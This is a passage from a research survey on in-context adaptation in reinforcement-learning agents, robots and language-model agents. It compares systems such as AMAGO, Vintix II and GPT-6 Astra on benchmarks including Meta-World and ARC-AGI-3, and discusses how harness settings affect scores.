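Other researchers couldn't simply repeat the experiment, because DeepMind did not release XLand. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) added that most academic laboratories lacked the resources for five weeks of training. They built XLand-MiniGrid, a free alternative that replaces the 3D world with a flat grid but keeps the production rules. In one task, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns both into a red circle, which the agent must then place beside a green circle. If the agent puts the purple square near a yellow circle instead, it can't complete the task in that trial.

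The grid worlds have up to three million sets of rules, with as many as 18 rules in a set. By default, the agent can see neither the rules nor the goal, whereas AdA could always see the goal. Their main advantage is speed. Training exceeded a million steps per second, a rate at which 100 billion steps would take about 28 hours. Even so, the researchers' agents struggled with the simplest sets of tasks, especially new ones. XLand-100B, a later dataset, contains recordings of agents learning in these grids, for use as training data. *Kinetix* (2024) extended open-ended training to physics-based control tasks.

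*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) presented an open-source agent similar in design to AdA. Its main contribution was a stable way to train transformers with long memories. In nine environments that depend heavily on recall, AMAGO scored 0.999, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier agent, a recurrent network. In a maze where the agent sees a clue at the first step and needs it at the last, AMAGO succeeded even when those steps were 10,000 apart.

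A longer memory didn't always improve adaptation. On Meta-World tasks with new goals, AMAGO's success rate fell slightly as its context grew, although its best training performance hardly changed. The agent can quickly infer the goal from rewards in these tasks, so a long history adds little. Grigsby and colleagues suspected that the longer context encouraged overfitting. They also noted that very few benchmarks that academic researchers could feasibly use required adaptation over thousands of steps.

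Another problem with training on many tasks is that those with larger rewards can dominate learning. Grigsby and colleagues addressed this in AMAGO-2 in 2024. Standard methods penalise the square of the error in predicted total reward. If a typical total reward is 10 in one game and 1,000 in another, a 10% error gives a penalty of 1 in the first and 10,000 in the second, so training mostly reduces errors in the second game. AMAGO-2 instead sorts predicted rewards into bins, so that similar percentage errors get similar penalties. Its policy learns to repeat actions that did better than expected, regardless of how much better. These changes improved results on several collections of tasks.

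According to Grigsby and colleagues, this problem limits agents well before they have trained on enough tasks to adapt to truly new ones. An agent trained on one game mainly needs memory, while an agent trained on several has to learn them all at once. Agents need to learn how to learn only when the training set is extremely varied.

### Finding objects in unfamiliar houses

Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *ReLIC*, studied a more lifelike problem, in which a simulated robot has to find small objects in a house it hasn't seen before. On each trial it starts in a random place and has 500 steps to find an object of a given type. The target changes from trial to trial, but the house and the positions of the objects stay the same. The researchers placed the objects at random, so the robot couldn't rely on knowing where such things are usually kept.

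The robot's success rate rose from 23% on the first trial to 43% after 15 trials, and its routes became more efficient. Another version, trained further, exceeded 55% after 80 trials, even though its context was eight times longer than any in training.

An agent with a Transformer-XL, the type of memory AdA used, succeeded about 10% of the time and didn't improve with experience. AdA's type of memory therefore doesn't guarantee adaptation. This doesn't contradict the AdA results, because the problem was different and all the agents in this comparison trained for 500 million steps, 200 times fewer than AdA.

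Elawady and colleagues also tracked how the ability to adapt developed during training. After 157 million steps, the robot still did no better on later trials than on the first. Between 262 million and 367 million steps, its success rate rose by only 2 percentage points on the first trial but by 10 after 15 trials, so most of that progress would not have been visible in first-trial scores alone.

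The robot could also use demonstrations, although it had never trained on any. After watching 16 expert routes through a house, it found objects 5 percentage points more often than after 16 trials of its own, so exploring for itself was nearly as useful as watching an expert.

### New objectives in 2026

Most research since AdA has studied smaller problems. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) describes projects on AdA's scale as rare exceptions. *METTA* (October 2026) tests its agents on standard locomotion tasks, Meta-World and simple mazes.

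Grigsby and colleagues argue that new environments are becoming cheap to generate, while rewards for every behaviour an agent might need are still hard to design. Their agent, MetaBFM, combines AdA's kind of training with a method that needs no rewards. It learns to describe each situation s by a list of numbers, φ(s), and to pursue many possible objectives, each represented by a list of weights, z. On a new task, it finds the weights that best explain the rewards it has received, by minimising

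Σ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ) · z)²

and then acts on the objective that those weights represent. As a simplified example, suppose φ records the height and forward speed of a simulated body. If rewards are higher whenever the body is low, the best z gives height a negative weight, and the agent crouches.

MetaBFM trained on 10,000 variations of a simulated walker, with rewards only for walking forward. It was then rewarded for walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch. An agent trained only by reward failed to respond to the new rewards, but MetaBFM kept improving well beyond two trials, the length of its training episodes.

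MetaBFM was less successful with unfamiliar tasks. It achieved near-perfect results on six Meta-World tasks with new goals, but failed on the five held-out tasks in ML45. It adapted again when a simple reward for reaching a hidden point was added to all 50 tasks. MetaBFM could therefore infer a new objective when it already had the necessary movements, but it couldn't learn an unfamiliar manipulation task.

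*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also applies this kind of training to a language model, which trains over several attempts at games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and then has to learn different games, such as Mastermind.

### Has anyone repeated the human comparison?

No one appears to have reproduced AdA's comparison with people, either in XLand or with a similar agent in another world. AMAGO, ReLIC and MetaBFM were compared with other agents. DeepMind's result therefore comes from one study of one agent, on tasks designed by the agent's developers.

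*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares language-model agents with 21 to 30 college students per game. It uses the scores of the best one, three and five players as its human baselines, a higher standard than AdA's comparison with ordinary players.

*PlayTrain* (2026) measured how much training an agent needs to match what people score in 100 seconds of play. It tested two standard algorithms that learn by changing the network's weights. On six of eight games, at least one algorithm reached the average score of 20 people, which took a million steps on one game and 81 million on another. AdA needed no such training on each new task, but only because it had already trained for 100 billion steps on others.

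## How quickly do agents trained on recorded behaviour adapt?

AdA learned to adapt by practising for reward, but many generalist control agents learn from recordings instead. Developers collect the observations and actions of expert agents in many environments, then train one network to predict the expert's next action. Such agents cover a wider range of games, machines and bodies than AdA did. They can adapt quickly after a demonstration of a new task, but often do much worse without one.

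### Why Gato's context was too short

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, a DeepMind network with 1.2 billion parameters. It was trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm, and could also caption photographs. Gato turns words, pieces of images, joint angles and button presses into tokens, the numbered units that language models use, and learns to predict the next token. Its training data for simulated control tasks came from specialist agents. The researchers kept only attempts that earned at least 80% of the expert's reward, so this data contained a lot of skilled play but very few examples of an agent improving.

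Many of these tasks look the same to the network. The Meta-World tasks, for example, all use the same simulated arm, sensors and controls, so the format of the observations doesn't reveal what the arm should do. To address this, the researchers began a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt taken from another attempt at the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the attempt, which often showed the finished result. During tests, they gave Gato up to the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. If Gato has already trained on the task, this prompt only has to identify which skill to use.

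A demonstration could in principle also teach Gato a new task, and Reed and colleagues describe this as the ideal. They held out four tasks to test adaptation, but concluded that demonstrations were too long for the context their hardware's memory allowed. The 94,600 recorded Meta-World attempts came to 3.39 billion tokens, or about 36,000 each, so a context of 1,024 tokens could hold less than 3% of one attempt. A 20-second attempt with the real robot arm took about 62,000 tokens, so the context could hold about a third of a second.

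The researchers therefore fine-tuned Gato on the held-out tasks, using a smaller version to save computation. On two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and assembling parts with the Meta-World arm, the network with the broadest earlier training learned best from a few demonstrations. In a 3D world where the agent collects apples, earlier training on only that kind of world was enough. In the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training outperformed all the pretrained ones, possibly because the game looks so different from the rest of the data.

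The full-size Gato also needed far more data for some changes to its block-stacking task than for others. When the blocks had unfamiliar shapes, fine-tuning on ten recorded attempts was enough to match the expert agent. Changing the goal took more data. Every stacking example in Gato's training showed a red block going onto a blue one, so to teach it to put blue on green, the researchers recorded 500 demonstrations over 2 hours and 45 minutes and added some simulated ones. The fine-tuned robot succeeded 60% of the time, while a network with no earlier training succeeded once in 200 attempts. These figures measure how much data fine-tuning needs, not how fast Gato could have adapted in context.

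JAT, an open-source successor to Gato, partly removed the obstacle. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) used two positions in the sequence for each time step, however detailed the observation. JAT's context could therefore cover more than 25 times as many steps of a Meta-World task as Gato's. But they tested JAT only on tasks from its training, and without a prompt, so its scores don't measure adaptation to held-out tasks. JAT failed completely at some Meta-World tasks, such as basketball. The researchers suspect that it couldn't distinguish between tasks that looked similar.

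### Learning a new game from a few demonstrations

A longer context helps only if training teaches the network to use it. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, using MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games. They trained two transformers on expert play in a game with several connected rooms, then gave both one demonstration of a different game, set in a labyrinth. The transformer trained on one attempt at a time scored −0.32, while the one trained on sequences of several attempts scored 0.78.

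The likely reason is that an agent rarely meets the same situation twice in one attempt, so earlier steps give little help in predicting the next action. If the sequence also contains another attempt at the same level, the network can find a similar situation there and use the expert's action. Raparthy and colleagues varied how often training sequences contained two attempts at the same level, a property they call trajectory burstiness. The agent learned new games from a demonstration better when more of its training sequences had this property. Larger networks, more data and more varied training tasks also helped.

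In the main experiments, the researchers trained agents on 12 MiniHack tasks or 12 Procgen games and tested them on four others from the same collection. The agents received one to seven demonstrations and generally scored higher with more. The researchers made the games unpredictable by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action in place of its new one. Otherwise, a simple program could succeed by looking up each situation in the demonstration and copying the expert's action. The repeated actions soon led to situations that the demonstration didn't contain. The transformer usually did better than this program, although the two were close in one Procgen game, Plunder.

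These were new games, but each demonstration came from the same level as the test. The agent had just seen an expert reach the goal in that layout, so it had little to discover. Its main problem was recovering when events differed from the recording.

In a stricter comparison with copying, Sridhar and colleagues tested REGENT, which combines copying with a transformer's prediction, against Retrieve and Play, which only copies. They supplied 25 to 100 demonstrations for each of five held-out Meta-World tasks, 2 to 20 for each held-out Procgen game, and at least 10,000 recorded steps for each held-out Atari game. An earlier Atari agent needed a million steps of experience to adapt to a new game through fine-tuning.

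Retrieve and Play did at least as well as JAT overall, even after the researchers fine-tuned JAT on the same demonstrations. A high score after demonstrations is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how well simple copying does. REGENT did consistently better than Retrieve and Play, but it also needed copying. When the researchers used the transformer's prediction alone, REGENT did no better than random in unfamiliar environments.

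Copying works best when the demonstrations cover the situations the agent will meet. For games with a fixed list of possible actions, Sridhar and colleagues proved an upper limit on the reward REGENT loses compared with the expert:

loss ≤ min{H, H² × (1 − e^(−10d))}

Here H is the number of steps in a trial, and d is the largest distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between any situation and its closest match in the demonstrations. Extra demonstrations can reduce d but never increase it, so they can only tighten the limit. The guarantee is weak, though. In a 100-step trial where each step is worth at most one point, the agent can't lose more than 100 points anyway, and the formula improves on that only if d is below about 0.001.

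REGENT also performed poorly on two Atari games that last about ten times as long as Pong, and with two simulated bodies it had not been trained on. The researchers suggest training on more bodies and improving how the agent searches long recordings.

### Improving without a demonstration

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, tested an agent from a cold start. Vintix has 300 million parameters and learned 87 tasks in four domains through Algorithm Distillation, which trains a network to continue the learning histories of other agents. Recording real histories for so many tasks can be slow and expensive, so the researchers made artificial ones by mixing an expert's actions with noise:

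action = (1 − ε) × expert's action + ε × random action

Over a history, ε falls from 1, where every action is random, to 0, where the expert chooses every action. The rewards therefore rise as they would for a real learner.

On its training tasks, Vintix started below the experts' level and approached it over repeated trials without being told which task it was facing. It also came close to the experts when the researchers changed gravity by 10% or made the air thicker, but it needed more trials.

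Completely new tasks were much harder. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the expert 100%, Vintix reached 47% at unlocking a door with the Meta-World arm. It stayed at 31% when opening a door inward with a pair of robot hands. It did no better than random at picking objects out of a bin, and worse than random at handling a kettle. The researchers concluded that it could not yet handle significantly new tasks, though it improved by trial and error on some of them.

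The artificial histories may be part of the reason, because they contain behaviour that gets steadily closer to an expert's but no example of an agent finding out what works. The network can continue this pattern in a familiar task because it has learned what the expert does there, but it may not have learned what better behaviour looks like in a new task. Polubarov and colleagues point instead to the number of training tasks, since earlier experiments with Algorithm Distillation had used many more, even for toy problems.

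The Vintix paper also compares its agent with JAT and REGENT on familiar tasks, where Vintix scored much higher. The comparison used Vintix's scores after it had stopped improving, so it shows that Vintix reached a higher level than the other agents, but not how quickly it got there.

### Vintix II with and without demonstrations

The team's next agent, Vintix II, came out in April 2026. It has 928 million parameters and trained on 209 tasks in ten domains, with 46 more held out. Polubarov and colleagues replaced Algorithm Distillation with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which trains the network to predict an expert's action from a sample of experience in the same task.

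The original method chose from a short list of actions, but a robot can apply any amount of force to a joint. Vintix II therefore builds each action gradually. It starts with random numbers, x₀, and moves them in small steps towards a suitable action. During training, the network sees points on the straight line between x₀ and the expert's action a*:

xₜ = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × a*

and learns to predict the direction of travel, a* − x₀. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions. This is useful when there are two good choices, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A network that simply averaged them would drive into the obstacle.

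The researchers first tested Vintix II with up to 2,500 steps of expert behaviour on each held-out task, equal to 25 attempts at a Meta-World task, and then from a cold start. The table uses the same scale as before. Where it gives a range, the figures are for individual tasks.

| Domain | What is new | With demonstrations | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | Road layouts | 102% | Similar |
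| ControlGym (physical systems) | Three systems to control | 100% | Similar |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | Weather | 92% | Similar |
| CityLearn (household energy) | Months of the year | 78% | Similar |
| Industrial-Benchmark | Settings above the training range | Similar to cold start | 100% |
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | Gravity and thickness of the air | Similar to cold start | 80% to 100% |
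| Kinetix (2D physics puzzles) | Six puzzles | Similar to cold start | 0% to 100%, median 25% |
| HumEnv (simulated humanoid) | Three poses or movements | Similar to cold start | 0% to 20% |
| Meta-World | The five ML45 test tasks | Better than cold start | 0% to 60% |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | Four tasks that the network could attempt | Better than cold start | −130% to 30% |

The demonstrations put Vintix II 63 percentage points ahead of its predecessor on the held-out Meta-World tasks, 17 points ahead on Bi-DexHands and 4 points ahead on MuJoCo. Vintix II also scored 8.2% higher than REGENT on the Meta-World tasks when both agents had 25 demonstrations.

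Polubarov and colleagues report that the agent performed about as well from a cold start as when prompted with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains. This is limited evidence that the agent can learn for itself, because in most of those domains the held-out tasks were close to the training tasks. In SinerGym, which supplied 11 of the 46 held-out tasks, the types of building were familiar and only the weather was new, so an agent could do well by using what it had learned in training. In Kinetix and HumEnv, the two scores were similar because both were low on most tasks, so the demonstrations didn't help much either.

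Increasing the prompt from 500 to 4,000 steps of expert behaviour improved the results in Meta-World, Industrial-Benchmark and SinerGym, but the other seven domains stayed about the same. A flat result can mean that the first 500 steps were enough, that the agent didn't need any, or that it couldn't use them. The cold-start scores help to distinguish these cases. In MuJoCo the agent was already close to the expert without a prompt, but in HumEnv it clearly had room to improve.

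The curves for the 209 training tasks show a similar problem. In most domains the agent improved over repeated trials from a cold start, but in Kinetix, ControlGym, MuJoCo and MetaDrive it was close to expert level on the first trial, so training had left it little to learn during the test.

The Meta-World training tasks provide better evidence of in-context adaptation, because the researchers gave each one a new goal position that stayed fixed between trials. The agent had already learned the movements but had to find the goal. It scored 85% from a cold start, 3% above REGENT with 100 demonstrations per task. The comparison isn't exact, because the goals in REGENT's tests moved between trials.

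### Why the cold start is harder

Starting without demonstrations seriously hurt Vintix II's performance on unfamiliar manipulation tasks. It scored 60% at locking a door with the Meta-World arm, 20% at unlocking one, 10% at inserting an object by hand, and 0% at both picking objects from a bin and closing a box.

Vintix II did worse than random in some attempts with the two robot hands. When closing a door that swings outward, it scored about 345 points, compared with 930 for a random agent and 1,380 for the expert. That is −130% on a scale where the random agent is 0% and the expert is 100%. The result hardly varied between runs, which suggests that the agent was repeating the wrong behaviour rather than trying different things. It may have carried over a habit from training, which included closing doors that swing inward.

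Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that these agents use information well but are still limited in exploring to find it. The training data may contribute to this. As with the first Vintix, it mixed an expert's actions with noise, so much of it contained some information about how to do the task well. An agent that starts an unfamiliar task without demonstrations has only its own attempts to learn from, and if they all fail in the same way, it learns little about what would work. Demonstrations solve this by supplying successful actions.

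To support the claim that the network uses its experience, the researchers measured how its choice of actions changed as they added expert behaviour to the context. The actions varied widely when the context was empty and became much more consistent with 500 steps. The researchers say this fits posterior sampling, but other procedures could produce the same narrowing. Because the contexts came from experts, the test also doesn't show whether the agent can collect useful information for itself.

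The network's separate input and output layers for each format also limit it. It can't control a robot with an unfamiliar set of sensors and joints, however many demonstrations it receives. The team considers this an open problem for all current agents of this type. They also think their dataset is too small. It has 710 million steps for 928 million parameters, or less than one step per parameter, while research on language models suggests about 20 tokens per parameter.

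### Robots that adapt in context and robots that keep training

Some of the fastest adaptation on robots also comes from demonstrations. GEN-1.5 needed one short demonstration per task to reach its 59% success rate. To measure how much the demonstration helped, a tester would also need the success rate without one. A robot might already be able to pick up a cup, and the demonstration might only show which cup to pick up.

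Adapting to damage or to a different body is a separate problem. A robot with a jammed joint still has the same sensors and controls, so an agent like Vintix II could at least try to work around the fault. Vintix II did well in tests with slightly different gravity, which is a mild version of this problem. It can't handle a robot with an extra joint, because the joint changes the format of the sensor data and controls. REGENT could process data from the two new bodies in its tests, but had trouble controlling them.

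The alternative is to keep training. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It had to pick up household objects in simulated homes, and at first it succeeded in about 30% of attempts at the training tasks. They then ran ten rounds of practice and training, with 20 attempts at each task per round. The largest experiment had 144 training tasks, or 28,800 attempts in total.

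The researchers compared three ways of using this experience. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on its successful attempts. The other two used a critic, a second network that learns to estimate how much reward an action will lead to. In the second, the model proposed 32 actions and the robot carried out the one that the critic rated highest. In the third, called OGPO, they trained the model itself to produce actions that the critic rated higher.

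The methods with a critic worked best and also improved performance outside the training tasks. With enough training tasks, success rates rose by up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and by up to 39 points for new objects. All the learning on which the new-object results relied took place before the test, on other objects, so this was an improvement in zero-shot performance.

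| System | Experience before the test | Change to the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5, in context | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | None | 59% success over ten tasks |
| GEN-1.5, fine-tuned | Five minutes of data per task | Ten training steps | 83% success over ten tasks |
| Gato, fine-tuned to stack blue on green | 500 real demonstrations and some simulated ones | Fine-tuning | 60% success |
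| π0.5 with a critic | 200 attempts at each training task, none with the test objects | Training between rounds | Up to 39 points higher with new objects |

The tasks and starting levels are too different to rank these systems by speed. But the table shows that learning can require different amounts of human demonstration and practice. GEN-1.5 needs a person to demonstrate each new task, though only for a few seconds. Korniak and colleagues' extra training needed no demonstrations, but it took thousands of attempts, all in simulation.

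Further training can also make a robot worse at other tasks. After practising a single task, the model often did worse with unfamiliar objects. In LIBERO, a different set of simulated tasks, more varied practice reduced this forgetting but didn't improve performance on new tasks. Even in the largest experiment, OGPO succeeded with wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below the original model. An agent that adapts in context doesn't risk this lasting damage, because wiping its memory restores its original behaviour.

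The version that chose among 32 proposed actions did better with wine bottles, succeeding 44% of the time. π0.5's weights stayed fixed in this version, but the system still learned through training because the critic's weights changed between rounds. To show that a robot adapted in context, a tester therefore has to check that the weights of every network stayed fixed, including any network that only helps choose actions.

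## How do agents built on language models compare with people?

Vintix II could not attempt a held-out task whose sensors and controls differed from those in its training data. Agents built on language models rarely have this problem, because a harness can convert almost any observation to text and read an action from the model's reply. Their weights stay fixed while they play, so they can learn a new game only through what remains in their context, such as earlier moves, notes and reasoning. In March 2026, the best of these agents could hardly play an unfamiliar puzzle game. By September, one of them was finishing levels in about half as many actions as a typical successful human player.

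Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize tested both people and models on the same kind of game without prior practice.

### What the player sees

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move and click on a cell, though many games use only some of these actions. Nobody explains what the keys do, which objects matter or how to win. Nothing on the grid moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

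In the game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and has to change a symbol in several ways, then bring it to a matching object. In vc33, the player changes the volume of objects until they reach certain heights. The designers left out numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go", which would give an advantage to players who knew them.

The first level of each game is a tutorial, and luck can be enough to finish it. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the chance that random play wins the first level of ls20 at 1 in 355, which is above the designers' general limit of 1 in 10,000.

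### The human players

The human players were members of the public who came to a centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 players, while ARC Prize gives 458 in its separate account of the human data. Players received $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level. The organisers asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

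About ten people tried each game, and a game counted as solvable if at least two of them independently finished every level the first time they saw it. All 135 games in the benchmark meet this standard because the designers revised or dropped any that didn't.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games applies to the testers as a group, and an individual does much worse. Players finished the game in 145 (42%) of the 342 attempts that ARC Prize lists for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

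More patient players might have done better. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people gave up long before the time limit. A player who was stuck could earn the same $5 by switching to an easier game. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, but everyone else still had this incentive to switch.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games by the benchmark's measure of efficiency relative to people.

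### From random search to GPT-6 Astra

StochasticGoose, from the company Tufa Labs, won the 2025 preview contest using a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, rather than a language model. It scored 12.58% on three private games, under an earlier version of the scoring. It learned by reinforcement learning which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions more often. ARC Prize reports that in the public game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks without effect before it learned what it could click on.

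The network learned by trial and error, but it did so by changing its weights, so this was not in-context adaptation. It searched more efficiently than random play and reached winning positions by chance, without working out the aim of a game. It took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels, or more than 14,000 per level.

When the full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of their play and reasoning. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* summarises the findings. The models sometimes noticed an action's local effect but didn't fit it into a general rule. They also mistook a game for a familiar one, or finished an early level without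 learning anything that helped on the next.

Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models | Standard | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's official setup | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
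| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares Astra's action counts with a human baseline. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score came from a run with lower reasoning effort.

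The baseline is a median, so Astra was more efficient than a typical successful player. It also finished far more games than a typical player. But the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize found that the strongest models tend either to fail a game or, once they understand how it works, to play it about as efficiently as people. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve, and agents that search by brute force still do.

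### What each harness keeps

The standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes, but after every action it discards the private reasoning the model did before replying. Astra's notes were very compact. One recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, that the player was facing west and that it was carrying nothing.

OpenAI examined the version of the harness in use in July and found that it also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds about 42 grids of 4,096 cells each. The sixth level of vc33 alone takes about 50 actions, so an agent could lose the record of its first moves before finishing the level.

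The Provider Adapter uses the context-management features that a model's developer designed for that model. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next. When the conversation grows too long, it replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

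| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting made a large difference with the standard harness and hardly any with the adapter. A model that loses its reasoning has to interpret the game again on every turn, so it benefits more from thinking longer than a model that can continue from where it left off. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

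The bottom row of the table is harder to explain. If the model does no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter has none to preserve, yet the score is still 61.5 points higher with the adapter. Compaction may explain much of the gain, since it keeps a summary of moves that the standard harness may discard. Oddly, the model also scored higher in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize did not test preserved reasoning and compaction separately, so its results don't show whether either explanation is correct.

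### Did the harness do the work?

The best evidence in TNW's sceptical article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses.

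OpenAI had already argued for the opposite interpretation in July, when it found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a conversation, and its products work this way. On this view, the model lacks memory it needs when it runs in the official harness.

The second reading fits the evidence better. The adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games, so it can't solve them for the model. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, and on easier games. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so much of the improvement came from the model. But an agent that adapts in context can use only the information in its context, which the harness controls. Wiping part of Astra's memory after every move lowered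 its score for the same reason that wiping the robot's memory made it forget which lid fitted the jar.

The adapter is also closer to the conditions for human players, who remember why they made their last move. Under the standard harness, a person would forget every thought after each action and have to rely on written notes. Even with the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and Astra was playing harder games.

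François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepts settings of this kind if all of a company's customers can use them and they were not developed for the benchmark. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

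The article's headline comparison doesn't show which model was better, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the harder private games.

### Scores since September

Several other models have since reached or come close to the maximum score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October and, in November, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

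ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores with both harnesses for two of these models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%, although it ranks below GPT-6.2 Astra on the list. The choice of harness can therefore change which model appears to adapt best.

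Many capable models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55% respectively. A model can be good at inferring a rule from examples chosen by someone else but poor at finding its own evidence and keeping track of it, at least with the harness it was tested with.

ARC Prize also runs a competition on a separate set of private games, for open-source agents that can run offline. Tufa Labs won again, with 72.56%. The company's leading mid-year entry, "The Duck", was a small open language model that treated each game as a coding problem, writing and running Python as it played, according to ARC Prize (2026). The company's earlier agents had searched for clickable objects instead.

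### Separating the causes

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far the surrounding software can raise a score. These results all come from the 25 public games.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Preserved reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Coding agent with files, Python and a program that checks its predictions | About 99% |

The last row comes from *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, a study of which parts of such an agent matter. The study compared an agent that only had to describe the game in words with one that also had to write an executable world model, which is a program that predicts what the game will do. A third agent received prompts to simplify its program, and a fourth also had to check that the program reproduced every past observation exactly. All four could run code.

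With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the agent that checked its program always scored highest, sometimes by a small margin, but it used far more resources. Requiring a program but no checks didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the agent that described the game in words did better than the one that had to write a world model. Moving to a stronger model or a higher effort setting often mattered more than the choice of agent.

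With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the agent that used words finished every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. So a strong model can do this without being told to build a simulator, although it may write small programs unprompted. The main comparison used one run per game for each setup, so small differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have seen material about the public games in training.

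Small changes to an agent's instructions can also affect its score. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* compared two versions of a coding agent that differed in a single instruction. The first version told the model to keep working until it had finished. The second told it to stop and report back whenever it was unsure, and a simple script then reminded it of its goal without giving advice. The second version's average score on the public games was between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model and effort setting, but it also used more computation.

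The agent still did worse than one designed for ARC-AGI-3. When a script, instead of the model, restarted levels after failures, the gap shrank by 34–60%. The model already had instructions about when to restart, so the script gave it no new facts about the game. Some of what looks like slow learning may therefore be a failure to act on information the agent already has.

Extra experience can lower an agent's scores. In a set of maze games from the same study, agents played seven tutorial mazes before each test maze. The tutorials lowered the scores of agents that used GPT-5.5. They helped agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol at one effort setting and had small, mixed effects at a higher one.

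Poor perception may also lower scores, since the models usually receive each picture as a block of text, but *ARC-AGI-3* argues that it isn't the main obstacle. In one version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University that let it search its past moves with Python. The model could evidently get the information it needed from the text. In the game bp35, it still scored 0% with the same harness.

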